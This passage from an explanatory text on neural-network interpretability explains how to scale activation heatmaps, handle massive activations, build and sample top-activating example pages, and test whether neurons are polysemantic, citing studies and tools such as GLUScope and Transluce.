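| On which class is each neuron high or low for that neuron? | Standardise each column, use a two-sided scale and show the original spread |
| To how many of the classes does each neuron respond? | Divide each column by its maximum and show the maxima separately |

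The last treatment is the best starting point for finding polysemantic neurons. Signed columns need to be divided by the largest absolute value instead. To compare two heatmaps, the builder has to set the same colour limits for both, because the default settings give each grid its own.

### Massive activations

Massive activations, the extreme values in a few residual-stream coordinates described in the previous section, cause the same problem as n4 on a much larger scale. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and roughly defined them as values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B (2023), they recorded a largest value of 2,622 and a median of 0.2 among the roughly 40,000 values for a short text.

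On a linear scale from 0 to 2,622 with 256 steps, each step covers about 10.2. The hundredth-largest value was 10.6, so only about 100 of the 40,000 cells would differ from the lightest colour.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 model versions from eight families and found that 20 met the 2024 definition of massive activations. The models' largest values ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27b-it, and gpt-oss-20b reached 43,008. In 22 of the 24, the maximum was in the residual stream. Heatmaps of MLP neurons are probably less affected by these extremes, although Chen and colleagues recorded the gate sums and the MLP outputs, not the product that the neuron passes on. Their heatmap of peak values by layer uses a logarithmic scale.

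*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that larger models often have larger peaks within the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia families. The survey by Chen and colleagues shows that size predicts the peak poorly across families and generations, so anyone building a heatmap has to measure the peak in the model they are using.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the extreme values in Qwen3-4B to one early layer, where the normalization step and the MLP together amplify the first token. A token's position matters much more than its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in all seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first in the text, but the same tokens rarely did so later on.

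A gated MLP can produce such values because each neuron multiplies two sums. If one input coordinate x is much larger than the others, both sums grow roughly in proportion to x, so their product grows roughly in proportion to x².

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether its output contains massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example and stayed between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four tokens. To test this, they fed the MLP random vectors and found that moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output. Moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

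Mao and colleagues dispute part of the earlier explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. That explanation assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged at the tokens concerned, which Mao and colleagues found approximately true in only one of six models. Both accounts involve an early MLP whose output grows with the square of its input.

Massive activations also depend on design choices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one component at a time. Activations in the standard design peaked at 3,818. An extra normalization step after each block reduced the peak to 520, and a gate on the attention output reduced it to about 200. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

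Trained models also vary in how much they rely on these values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a range of models and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error in which lower is better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977 for LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 for Falcon-2-11B. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. A coordinate's brightness therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on it.

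Three precautions keep massive activations from spoiling a heatmap:

- **Record in a number format with enough range.** Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 exceed the limit of the float16 format, about 65,500, and turn into infinities. An infinite value leaves the software with no usable upper limit for the colours. The bfloat16 format takes the same space and has a far wider range.
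- **Check more than the first token.** In Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, massive activations appear at every token.
- **Draw the extreme coordinates separately.** A strip with its own logarithmic scale keeps them in view, and the remaining coordinates can then share a linear scale.

### Patterns that a well-scaled grid shows reliably

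A column that is blank in every row means the neuron responded to nothing in the reference dataset. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these "dead" neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues note that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their data, so "inactive on this dataset" is a more accurate label than "dead". In models with SiLU, exact zeros are rare, so the heatmap's builder has to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as inactive.

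A column that is dark in every row belongs to an always-on unit, like n4 or the coordinates in Gemma 3 that are extreme at every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a milder case called outlier features, which are residual-stream coordinates with large values at many tokens. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were coordinates that carry massive activations. Their test only required values above 6 at 6% of tokens in a quarter of the layers, so some of these columns may be dark in only some rows.

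A saturated unit looks like an always-on unit, but its activation is high because it has reached the ceiling of the nonlinear function. This can happen with functions such as the sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1, but not with ReLU or SiLU, which have no ceiling. Standardising each column hides both always-on and dead units, so finding them requires a colour scale shared across columns.

Some neurons' activity depends on a token's position. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active, using encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Some activated only within certain ranges of positions, whatever the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position. On a grid with positions as rows and neurons as columns, averaged over many texts, each of these neurons has sharp dark bands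 that stay in place when the kind of text changes.

On a grid with classes as rows, a neuron that responds only to token position can look selective for a class if the classes differ in text length. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at the first 50 tokens of every text and 0 afterwards. Its mean activation is 0.5 on a class of 100-token texts and 0.1 on a class of 500-token texts, although its output doesn't depend on the content of either. Using texts of equal length removes the difference.

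Class-selective columns have one or a few dark cells and are light elsewhere. Clear examples are the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the early layers of OPT. One neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather" with different capitalisation and spacing, and another in layer 10 detects forms of "school". The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. To qualify, a neuron had to activate at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. Voita and colleagues excluded the start-of-text token because many neurons activated mostly on it.

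### Why a polysemantic column can look selective

A dark cell in a grid of class means relates only to the first of those two conditions: the neuron responds when the class is present. The second condition is that it responds to little else, and a grid can test this only against the classes in its rows. If the builder leaves sport out of the running matrix, the evidence that n2 is polysemantic disappears:

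| Class | n1 | n2 | n1, standardised | n2, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Standardising makes the two neurons' values identical. In the raw values, n2 even looks like the cleaner code detector, because it doesn't activate on French at all. Similarly, the cat-and-car channel in InceptionV1 would look like a cat detector on a grid with rows only for cats, birds and flowers.

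Adding classes makes this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out, because the builder can only add concepts that come to mind. A row's average can also hide a response to a few of its images. If a neuron responds only to the fronts of cars, and a row for vehicles contains mostly ships, aircraft and bicycles, the average will be low. A grid can therefore show that a neuron responds to several of the listed classes, but not that it responds to only one concept.

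A row for a large random sample of other inputs provides a partial check. This row should show the maximum activation, because the mean can hide a strong response to a small share of the sample. If 2% of the sample is about sport, and n2 has a mean activation of 0.6 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean for the row is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which looks like zero. Its maximum is at least 0.6, as high as its mean on code. A high maximum shows that something outside the listed classes activates the neuron strongly, but the builder has to look at the individual inputs to find out what.

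## Viewing one neuron on text and images

Researchers examine inputs one neuron at a time to find out what activates a neuron outside the listed classes. The usual display is a page of top-activating examples, the inputs in the reference dataset on which the neuron's activation is highest. For a language model, these are short passages with each token shaded according to its activation. For an image network, they are pictures with the regions that activate the neuron marked. Such a page can reveal concepts that nobody thought to include in a grid. But it shows only a few of the neuron's activations, and how the builder selects and colours them can hide a second concept.

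### Building a page of text examples

After recording the neuron's activations on the reference dataset, the builder scores each text by its highest activation. The page then shows the highest-scoring texts, each cut to a window of words around the peak.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied this procedure to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their reference dataset combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, in excerpts of at most 95 tokens. The first 30 tokens of each excerpt were a standard chat prefix, which left at most 65 for a web passage.

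Scoring whole texts ensures that each text appears only once in the list. Otherwise, a manual that repeats the same command 40 times could fill the page. This does not remove near-copies, such as the same legal notice on many websites, so the builder should also delete duplicates from the dataset.

The window matters because a neuron's activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. If a neuron responds to the second mention of a name and the window leaves out the first, the reader can't see why the name is shaded. Later words cannot have caused the activation, but they can still help explain it, because the model is predicting the next token and a neuron may respond because a particular word is likely to follow.

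Token shading can show that passages on different subjects have something in common. For neuron 8883 in layer 31 of the Llama model, the top passages include a notice to shareholders, a Russian message about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian text about black holes. These passages share the letters "ab", which appear in "ABLE", "наборов" (the first three letters are Cyrillic for "nab"), "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". A reader who saw only the subjects might well call the neuron polysemantic. Of five descriptions that a language model proposed for this neuron, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86 on an automated test, while one based on technical words scored 0.04.

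A histogram helps the reader judge how typical the examples are. It shows how many tokens fall into each range of activation, usually with a logarithmic vertical axis, because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones. The peaks of 16 texts shown on a page, drawn from a dataset of 20 million tokens, make up 0.00008% of the recorded activations.

### From coloured text to Neuronpedia and Transluce

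Karpathy, Johnson and Li coloured text in this way in 2015 to show how individual cells of a recurrent network, an older type of language model, responded to each character. In 2022 Neel Nanda published Neuroscope, a website with the top-activating texts for every neuron in a range of language models. Gerstner and Schütze note in *GLUScope* (2026) that Neuroscope gives little information beyond these texts and does not cover newer models.

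OpenAI's neuron viewer added examples with lower activations. According to Gerstner and Schütze, it shows texts from several activation ranges, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, along with a tentative explanation by GPT-4. It also lists related neurons and the tokens most closely associated with the neuron's input and output weights.

Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a game where players wrote and voted on explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Some players soon pointed out that many neurons seemed to have several meanings, and the game had no separate place to record each one. Neuronpedia has since become a large research platform. As of February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze describe it as primarily for exploring learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, rather than neurons.

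Transluce's display gives each neuron two lists, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. This is useful for gated neurons, whose activations can have either sign. One neuron in the Llama model has its most negative activations in passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations are in passages that mention the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast. A language model wrote a description of each list from 10 to 20 examples.

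### Overlays, masks and crops for images

Overlaying a channel's activation map on an image means enlarging the map to the image's size, converting its values to colours and making the colours partly transparent. The map is usually much coarser than the image. For example, a 14 × 14 map over an image 224 pixels wide has one value for each square of 16 × 16 pixels. Smooth edges in the overlay therefore come from the enlargement and do not show where the response ends.

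An overlay of this kind shows where the response occurs, which may not be where its cause is. Each position in a deep layer draws on a large area of the picture, and in a vision transformer it can draw on all of it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, mapped the regions that a unit's response depends on using RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and measures how the unit's activation changes. They also checked their main results with a second method of this type, and the broad ranking of the models stayed the same.

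A mask shows or hides each area of a picture instead of colouring it by activation. Feucht and Bau describe work that leaves visible only the areas where a channel's activation is in its top 1%. Masks make many pictures easy to compare at a glance, but a fixed threshold can remove a concept completely. For example, if a channel's activation reaches 10 on cats and 4 on cars, and the cutoff for the top 1% is 5, the masked pictures would show cats but no cars.

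Cropping removes everything outside a box around the peak. Colin and colleagues cut squares of 96 × 96 pixels, about 18% of each picture's area, to compare them with people's written descriptions. A crop draws attention to the part that matters most but can hide context that explains it. It also keeps only one responding region. If a channel responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, and a picture shows a cat sitting on a car, the crop may leave out the car's front because the cat produces the higher peak.

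As in a grid, the ranking of pictures depends on how the builder summarises the map. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) ranks pictures by a unit's average activation over all patches, which favours concepts that fill the frame. A texture that produces 2 at all 196 positions averages 2, while a small object that produces 10 at four positions and 0 elsewhere averages about 0.2. Ranking by the maximum reverses the order. If one neuron responds to both, each ranking might show only one of them.

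### Scaling the shades

The shade of a token can be relative to the highest activation in its own passage or to the neuron's highest activation anywhere. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to database queries and more weakly to cricket reports. The table gives the most active token in each of three passages:

| Token | Activation | Shade relative to the passage | Shade relative to the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
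| "SELECT" in a database query | 6.0 | 100% | 100% |
| "wicket" in a cricket report | 1.5 | 100% | 25% |
| "the" in a recipe | 0.1 | 100% | 2% |

Scaling by passage makes cricket easy to see, but it also makes "the" in the recipe look just as important. Readers who distrust faint responses then can't tell a weaker second concept from noise. If one passage contains both a query and a cricket score, the query sets the maximum, so the cricket score is still dim.

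Scaling by neuron shows that the recipe is irrelevant, but makes the cricket passage faint enough to overlook. A single extreme value makes it fainter still. If the neuron reaches 60 at the start of some text, the database query falls to 10% and the cricket passage to 2.5%. The best default is to scale by neuron, exclude such outliers when setting the limit, and print each passage's highest activation beside it. An option to switch to passage scaling lets the reader examine faint passages.

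Some displays round the activations or reduce them to a highlight. Chiaburu and colleagues convert activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the unit's maximum and every negative value becomes 0. Setting negative values to 0 doesn't affect units that are never negative, but it would erase all of a gated neuron's negative activations. Rounding also removes weak responses. If the maximum is 15, an activation of 0.7 becomes 0.

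Choi and colleagues highlighted tokens in the text they gave to the language model that wrote their descriptions. They marked tokens above a certain quantile, and adjusted the quantile so that every prompt contained at least three marked tokens. Two automated scoring models rated the resulting descriptions higher than those written from a list of tokens with scores from 0 to 10. The comparison did not involve human readers, who may find shades easier to read than columns of numbers. All tokens above the threshold are also highlighted in the same way, which hides differences in strength between concepts, and a weaker concept may not be highlighted.

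### Choosing how many examples to show

A short list can miss a second concept by chance. Suppose 10% of a neuron's strongest examples concern cricket and the rest concern databases, in random order. The probability that a list contains no cricket is 0.9 multiplied by itself once per example:

| Examples on the page | Chance of no cricket example |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 9 | 39% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

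A single cricket report among 16 passages may look like an accident, and the chance of seeing at least two is only about 49%.

A longer list solves this only if the two concepts produce similar activations. If 2,000 texts about databases all activate the neuron more strongly than any cricket report, the first cricket report is at rank 2,001. Showing 50 examples instead of 16 gives the reader more texts about databases and makes them more confident in the wrong label. Some methods cluster the examples by similarity to separate concepts in a long list, but they can find only concepts that appear in the list.

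Reference images for a channel work in a similar way. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict a channel's response after seeing either one or nine examples. People tended to do better with nine, and they also did better when the display included images with the lowest activations. They were correct 73% of the time with one strongly activating example, and 91% of the time with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating examples.

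### Sampling below the top

To find a weaker concept, the builder has to include examples from lower activation ranges. Take a dataset of 20 million tokens in which a neuron has these activations:

| Content | Number of tokens | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 2,000 | 4 to 6 |
| Cricket | 1,000 | 2 to 3 |
| Everything else | 19,997,000 | below 1 |

The top 16 examples are all about databases. The builder could instead choose ten random tokens from the 20,000 in the top 0.1%. Cricket makes up 5% of these, so the sample has about a 40% chance of including it. The builder could also divide the activations into ranges of equal width, such as 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, in which case every example from the range between 2 and 3 would be about cricket. Ranges of equal width are better for finding rare responses of moderate strength, while ranges by rank show what the neuron does most of the time.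 Either kind needs a count beside each range, so the reader knows whether it contains ten tokens or ten million.

Lower ranges also have disadvantages. If a layer stores overlapping concepts, some of its weak activations are interference, so a neuron with one meaning can look polysemantic when the examples come from near zero. Sampling from a wide range can also miss a rare second concept. This dataset has 19.98 million tokens below the top 0.1%, and a few examples drawn from them would almost certainly miss any concept with only 1,000 tokens.

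Still, there is evidence that the lower ranges matter. Choi and colleagues chose top-activating examples because earlier work had found them useful, but they sometimes saw model behaviours that depended on weaker activations. Neurons that contributed a lot to these behaviours were active at levels outside the range shown on their pages, so their descriptions might not apply. The researchers planned to cover lower quantiles in later work.

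A neuron can respond to two concepts even when the histogram of its activations has a single hump. If two equally common concepts each produce a bell-shaped spread of activations with the same standard deviation, the combined histogram has two humps only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A chart of which concepts occur in each activation range would separate them, but it requires labeled examples.

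### The four sign combinations in GLUScope

Gated neurons can hide a concept in another way. Their activation is Swish(gate) × in, where Swish is another name for SiLU and "in" is the up sum. Both gate and in can be positive or negative, so there are four possible sign combinations:

| Gate | In | Swish(gate) | Activation | Colour on a blue–red scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.93 | 15.7 | Red |
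| 4 | −4 | 3.93 | −15.7 | Blue |
| −1 | 4 | −0.27 | −1.08 | Blue |
| −1 | −4 | −0.27 | 1.08 | Red |

A gate value and an in value of 4 give a positive activation, and so do a gate value of −1 and an in value of −4. A heatmap of the product therefore shows both tokens in red, although both values are positive for one token and negative for the other.

The two kinds of positive activation also differ greatly in size. Swish grows without limit as a positive gate increases. For negative gates, it reaches a minimum of about −0.28 near a gate of −1.28, then returns towards zero as the gate becomes more negative. An activation with a negative gate is therefore at most about 0.28 times the size of `in`. For Swish-gated neurons in general, activations with a positive gate will usually fill a ranked list.

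GLUScope, the tool that Gerstner and Schütze released in February 2026, shows the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, an open language model, on 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens each, just over 20 million tokens in total. For each neuron and sign combination, they recorded how often the combination occurred and the average and extreme values of four quantities: gate, Swish(gate), in and the final activation. A GLUScope page shows 16 texts for each quantity in each combination, or 256 examples. Some lists repeat each other because, when the gate is positive, a higher gate always gives a higher Swish(gate), so the two quantities put the texts in the same order.

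In each passage, GLUScope colours only the tokens with the relevant sign combination, and a reader can point at a token to see its exact value. The passage ends two tokens after the token of interest. Recording the whole model took about five days on one GPU, and each page takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate. The website includes only a few selected neurons, but researchers can generate pages for others from the published data.

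Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the benefit with neuron 31.9634, in the model's last layer. Its output weights closely match the direction that makes the model predict "again". Its gate and in weights both point roughly opposite to that direction. Because these two sets of weights are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and in values to have the same sign on most tokens, which would make most activations positive. Instead, 67.7% of activations had a positive gate value and a negative in value, so their product was negative.

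The combinations had very different examples:

| Gate | In | Share of activations | Most extreme activation | Pattern in the top examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | 3.48 | None that they could find |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | An adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" usually follows |
| Negative | Positive | Part of the remaining 15% | Not given in their discussion | None that they could find |
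| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | "Again" is often the next word, or a plausible one |

The "again" pattern fits the weights. The gate and in weights point away from "again", so both sums become negative when the residual stream already contains a signal for it. Their product is then positive, and the neuron adds more of the same signal. A typical example is the word "once", as in "once again".

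A conventional page would probably not show this pattern. The neuron's highest activations include tokens where gate and in are both positive, with values up to 3.48, and the strongest of these are hard to interpret. One is "door" before "often", and the next is the end of "volcanoes" before "body". The "again" examples reach only 1.58. Transluce's separate lists for positive and negative activations would not help much either, since both kinds of positive activation are ranked in the same list.

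This example covers a single neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze already had reason to associate it with "again" when they read the examples. They did not ask other people to find the pattern, and the display alone cannot show how much such small activations affect the prediction. It is also unclear whether the neuron is polysemantic, because "again" is an adverb, like "meanwhile" and "later", and the two readable patterns could be parts of one function. The example does show that a gated neuron's strongest positive activations can be a poor guide to its other positive activations. For a gated neuron, the builder should therefore show the four combinations separately, or at least include the gate and in values beside each example.

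### Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new input. Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could make such predictions for channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images with very high and very low activations for one channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

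In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine image models. Colin and colleagues later tested its 50% baseline and replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks, one of which asks participants to click where a unit responds in a new picture.

| Experiment | Participants | Baseline | Result |
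|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, choice between two pictures | 10, then 23 in a second experiment | 50% | 92% correct with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images (first experiment) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, same choice for nine models | More than 1,900, at least 63 of whom passed the quality checks for each model | 50% | About 80% correct with photographs |
| Colin and colleagues, same choice with uninformative references in place of the strong ones | 62 for ResNet-50, 46 for ViT-B/32 | 50% expected | 60.0% and 53.6% correct |
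| Colin and colleagues, clicking on a new picture | 377 across both new tasks | A score of 50 for a click at the average activation | Median scores from 71 to 86 for six models |

In the first experiment, photographs were clearly more helpful than the synthetic images, which were feature visualizations. Participants who saw photographs were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, familiarity with image networks made no significant difference, so a page of real examples can be useful to non-specialists.

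These high scores depend on the choice of extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile, where a picture still activates the unit more than 99% of pictures do. Accuracy fell sharply, and was close to chance with synthetic references. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which they tested only with photographs. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy in the harder ones. People therefore learn from top examples to recognise other top examples, but learn much less about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

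The 50% baseline is also too low. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strong reference images with pictures from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the unit, participants still did better than chance. They could use the weak reference images to work out what the unit does not respond to and rule out one of the two photographs. In the first study by Borowski and colleagues, people without any reference images scored close to 50%, which fits this explanation because they had no weak examples to use.

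The correction reverses the order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but according to Colin and colleagues, ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its corrected baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its own. These baselines come from new participants and cover only these two models, so they cannot be used to correct the scores of the other seven.

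Clicking removes the wrong answer that people could eliminate. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. They then clicked on a new picture. Let p be the share of pixels whose activation is no higher than at the clicked point, and m the share that are no higher than the picture's average activation. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

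s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If 80% of the pixels are below the average activation, m is 0.8. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, but clicks spread evenly over the picture would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.35 here. The results of 71 to 86 on a 100-point scale are therefore well above random clicking, but they are not percentages of correct answers.

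In the other task, participants described the unit in their own words. Colin and colleagues used a model that measures how well text and images match to compare each description with crops of the strongest examples. The median scores of the six models ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with 0.19 for a description of a different unit. Models whose units were easier to locate also tended to have units that were easier to describe.

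Results on both tasks were better for models whose units respond in small, well-defined areas. The rank correlation for clicking was 0.91, but this was based on only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found no reliable one. Compact regions in an overlay are therefore weak evidence that a particular unit is easy to understand.

### What the experiments imply for polysemantic units

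A high prediction score does not show that a unit has only one meaning. For example, one InceptionV1 channel responds to both cats and car fronts. If the nine reference images include both, a participant can correctly match a new car front to the cars without working out what the channel represents. If all nine images and the new picture show cats, the participant will also answer correctly but never learn that the channel responds to cars. People should have trouble mainly when the reference images show only one concept and the new picture shows the other.

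This could explain why accuracy fell with less extreme pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues argued against it because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and they concluded that moderately activating pictures probably involved the same behaviour as the extreme ones. But two concepts can produce a single peak if their activations overlap enough. Alternatively, moderately activating pictures may be harder to judge because they contain a less typical version of the same concept. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not label the concepts in the pictures.

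Some evidence suggests that a mixture of concepts makes a unit harder to understand. In an informal comparison of examples, Borowski and colleagues observed that difficult channels often had diverse reference images or features that did not match any human concept, while easy ones contained clear shapes or parts of objects. The researchers were also often surprised that participants had found the right answer for a difficult channel, and did not know how.

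The 2026 experiment cannot settle the matter, because Colin and colleagues tested features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. They chose these features to avoid polysemanticity and assumed that each represents one concept. There is reason for caution, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that several common measures of how interpretable such features are did not correlate with one another. The measures also did not correlate with a score for how well a language model could predict the features' activations from a written explanation.

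All these experiments used images. The closest equivalent for text comes from Choi and colleagues, who had a person describe 100 neurons using the same examples that their automated system received. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. When a different model made the predictions, the averages fell to 0.34 and 0.38. The person was one of the researchers and could revise each description to improve its score, so these results are weak evidence of how well an ordinary reader would do.

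A description also gains little on this score by identifying a weaker second concept. To choose between descriptions, Choi and colleagues used 20 top-activating passages and five random ones. A description that mentions only databases could score very well even if the neuron also responds moderately to cricket, because the test passages would rarely mention cricket. A fairer test, for people or for models, would include passages from each activation range and, for gated neurons, from each sign combination.

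Readers' confidence is not a reliable check. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about units from the image model DINOv2, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating responses, and its participants agreed least about what the units represented.

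## Deciding which neurons are polysemantic

A display can mark a neuron as polysemantic only after some test has flagged it. The most common tests work from a neuron's inputs. They check whether the inputs that activate it contain one concept or several unrelated ones, and they differ mainly in where the concepts come from:

| Test | Source of the concepts | Evidence of polysemanticity | Main assumption |
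|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | Labels that people have given to the inputs | Inputs with unrelated labels activate the neuron | The labels cover every concept that matters |
| Activation ranges | The same kind of labels | Different labels occupy different ranges of activation | Each concept produces a compact range |
| Clustering | Groups of similar activating inputs | The groups have dissimilar descriptions | The groups reflect differences that matter to the neuron |

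### Labelled concepts and selectivity

A selectivity index compares a neuron's response to its preferred class with its response to the other classes. One common version takes the highest class mean and the average of the other class means, and divides their difference by their sum. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (no response to any other class). For the earlier matrix of code, French and sport, it gives:

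| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class mean | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 41 |
| Average of the other two | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Selectivity index | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Classes above half the neuron's maximum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The index correctly identifies n1 as selective. But a low index does not identify polysemantic neurons, because n3 and n4 respond about equally to everything and score lower than n2, which responds to two of the three classes. The last row is more useful for finding candidates, which are neurons that respond to several classes but not all of them. Someone then has to judge whether a candidate's classes are unrelated, as code and sport are, or related, as cricket and football would be.

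Very different activation patterns can have the same class means, so a test on individual inputs is better. A standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the concept scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

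A neuron's second concept lowers its AUROC for the first when the comparison inputs include that second concept, so the builder should test each concept against inputs that contain none of the other suspected concepts. Suppose n2 outputs 0.6 on every code and sport input and 0 on every French one, with equal numbers of each. Its AUROC for code is only 0.75 against sport and French together, because code inputs tie with sport inputs, but 1 against French alone.

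*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. Its "neurons" are coordinates of a model's hidden states, not MLP units. A coordinate is salient for a class if its average absolute activation on that class is among the top 30%, and polysemantic if it is salient for more than one class. In GPT-2, the salient coordinates for the two classes of IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, overlapped by more than 60%.

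This figure probably overstates polysemanticity, because the rule doesn't test whether a coordinate responds more to one class than to another. Applied to the running matrix with the top two neurons for each class, the rule selects n4 and n1 for code, n4 and n3 for French, and n4 and n2 for sport. It flags only n4, which is always high, and misses n2. Using absolute values causes another problem on IMDB, where the classes are positive and negative reviews. A coordinate that is near −2 on negative reviews and near 2 on positive ones is salient for both, although it tracks a single concept, sentiment.

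### Separation by activation range

Haider and colleagues' main proposal, NeuronLens, assigns each concept a range of activations within a coordinate, from 2.5 standard deviations below the concept's average activation to 2.5 above it. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 on sports news and 3 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. The ranges are 0.25 to 1.75 and 2.25 to 3.75, so an activation of 1.2 indicates sports news. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the ranges become −0.5 to 2.5 and 1.5 to 4.5, and an activation of 2 falls in both. If the standard deviations are equal, the ranges separate completely only when the averages are more than five standard deviations apart.

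The method assumes that each concept's activations form a bell curve. Haider and colleagues checked this on five datasets in Llama-3.2-3B, and between 91% and almost 100% of coordinates came within 10% of a normal distribution. The activations of MLP neurons often don't fit this shape, because many of these neurons are at or near zero on most inputs. For example, the earlier neuron outputs 6.0 on one input of code and 0 on nine others. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 1.8, so its range for code is −3.9 to 5.1. This range includes the nine inputs where the neuron outputs 0 and excludes the only one that activates it.

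Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal, but their measurements vary widely. In BERT, an older language model, the overlap was below 25% in 86% of the comparisons between pairs of classes from DBPedia-14, a set of articles in 14 categories. In Llama, on a dataset of emotions, it was below 25% in only 4% of the comparisons and above 75% in 42%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges cannot fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

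They also tested the ranges by intervention. They set selected coordinates to zero only when the activation fell within the range for a target class, and compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero on every input. On DBPedia-14, the average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and intervention | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, every activation | −0.810 | −0.154 |
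| GPT-2, target range only | −0.782 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, every activation | −0.992 | −0.912 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, target range only | −0.986 | −0.663 |

In GPT-2, the ranges isolate the target class well, but in Llama, removing one class's range still ruins the model's performance on most other classes. Some of the benefit may come from changing fewer activations.

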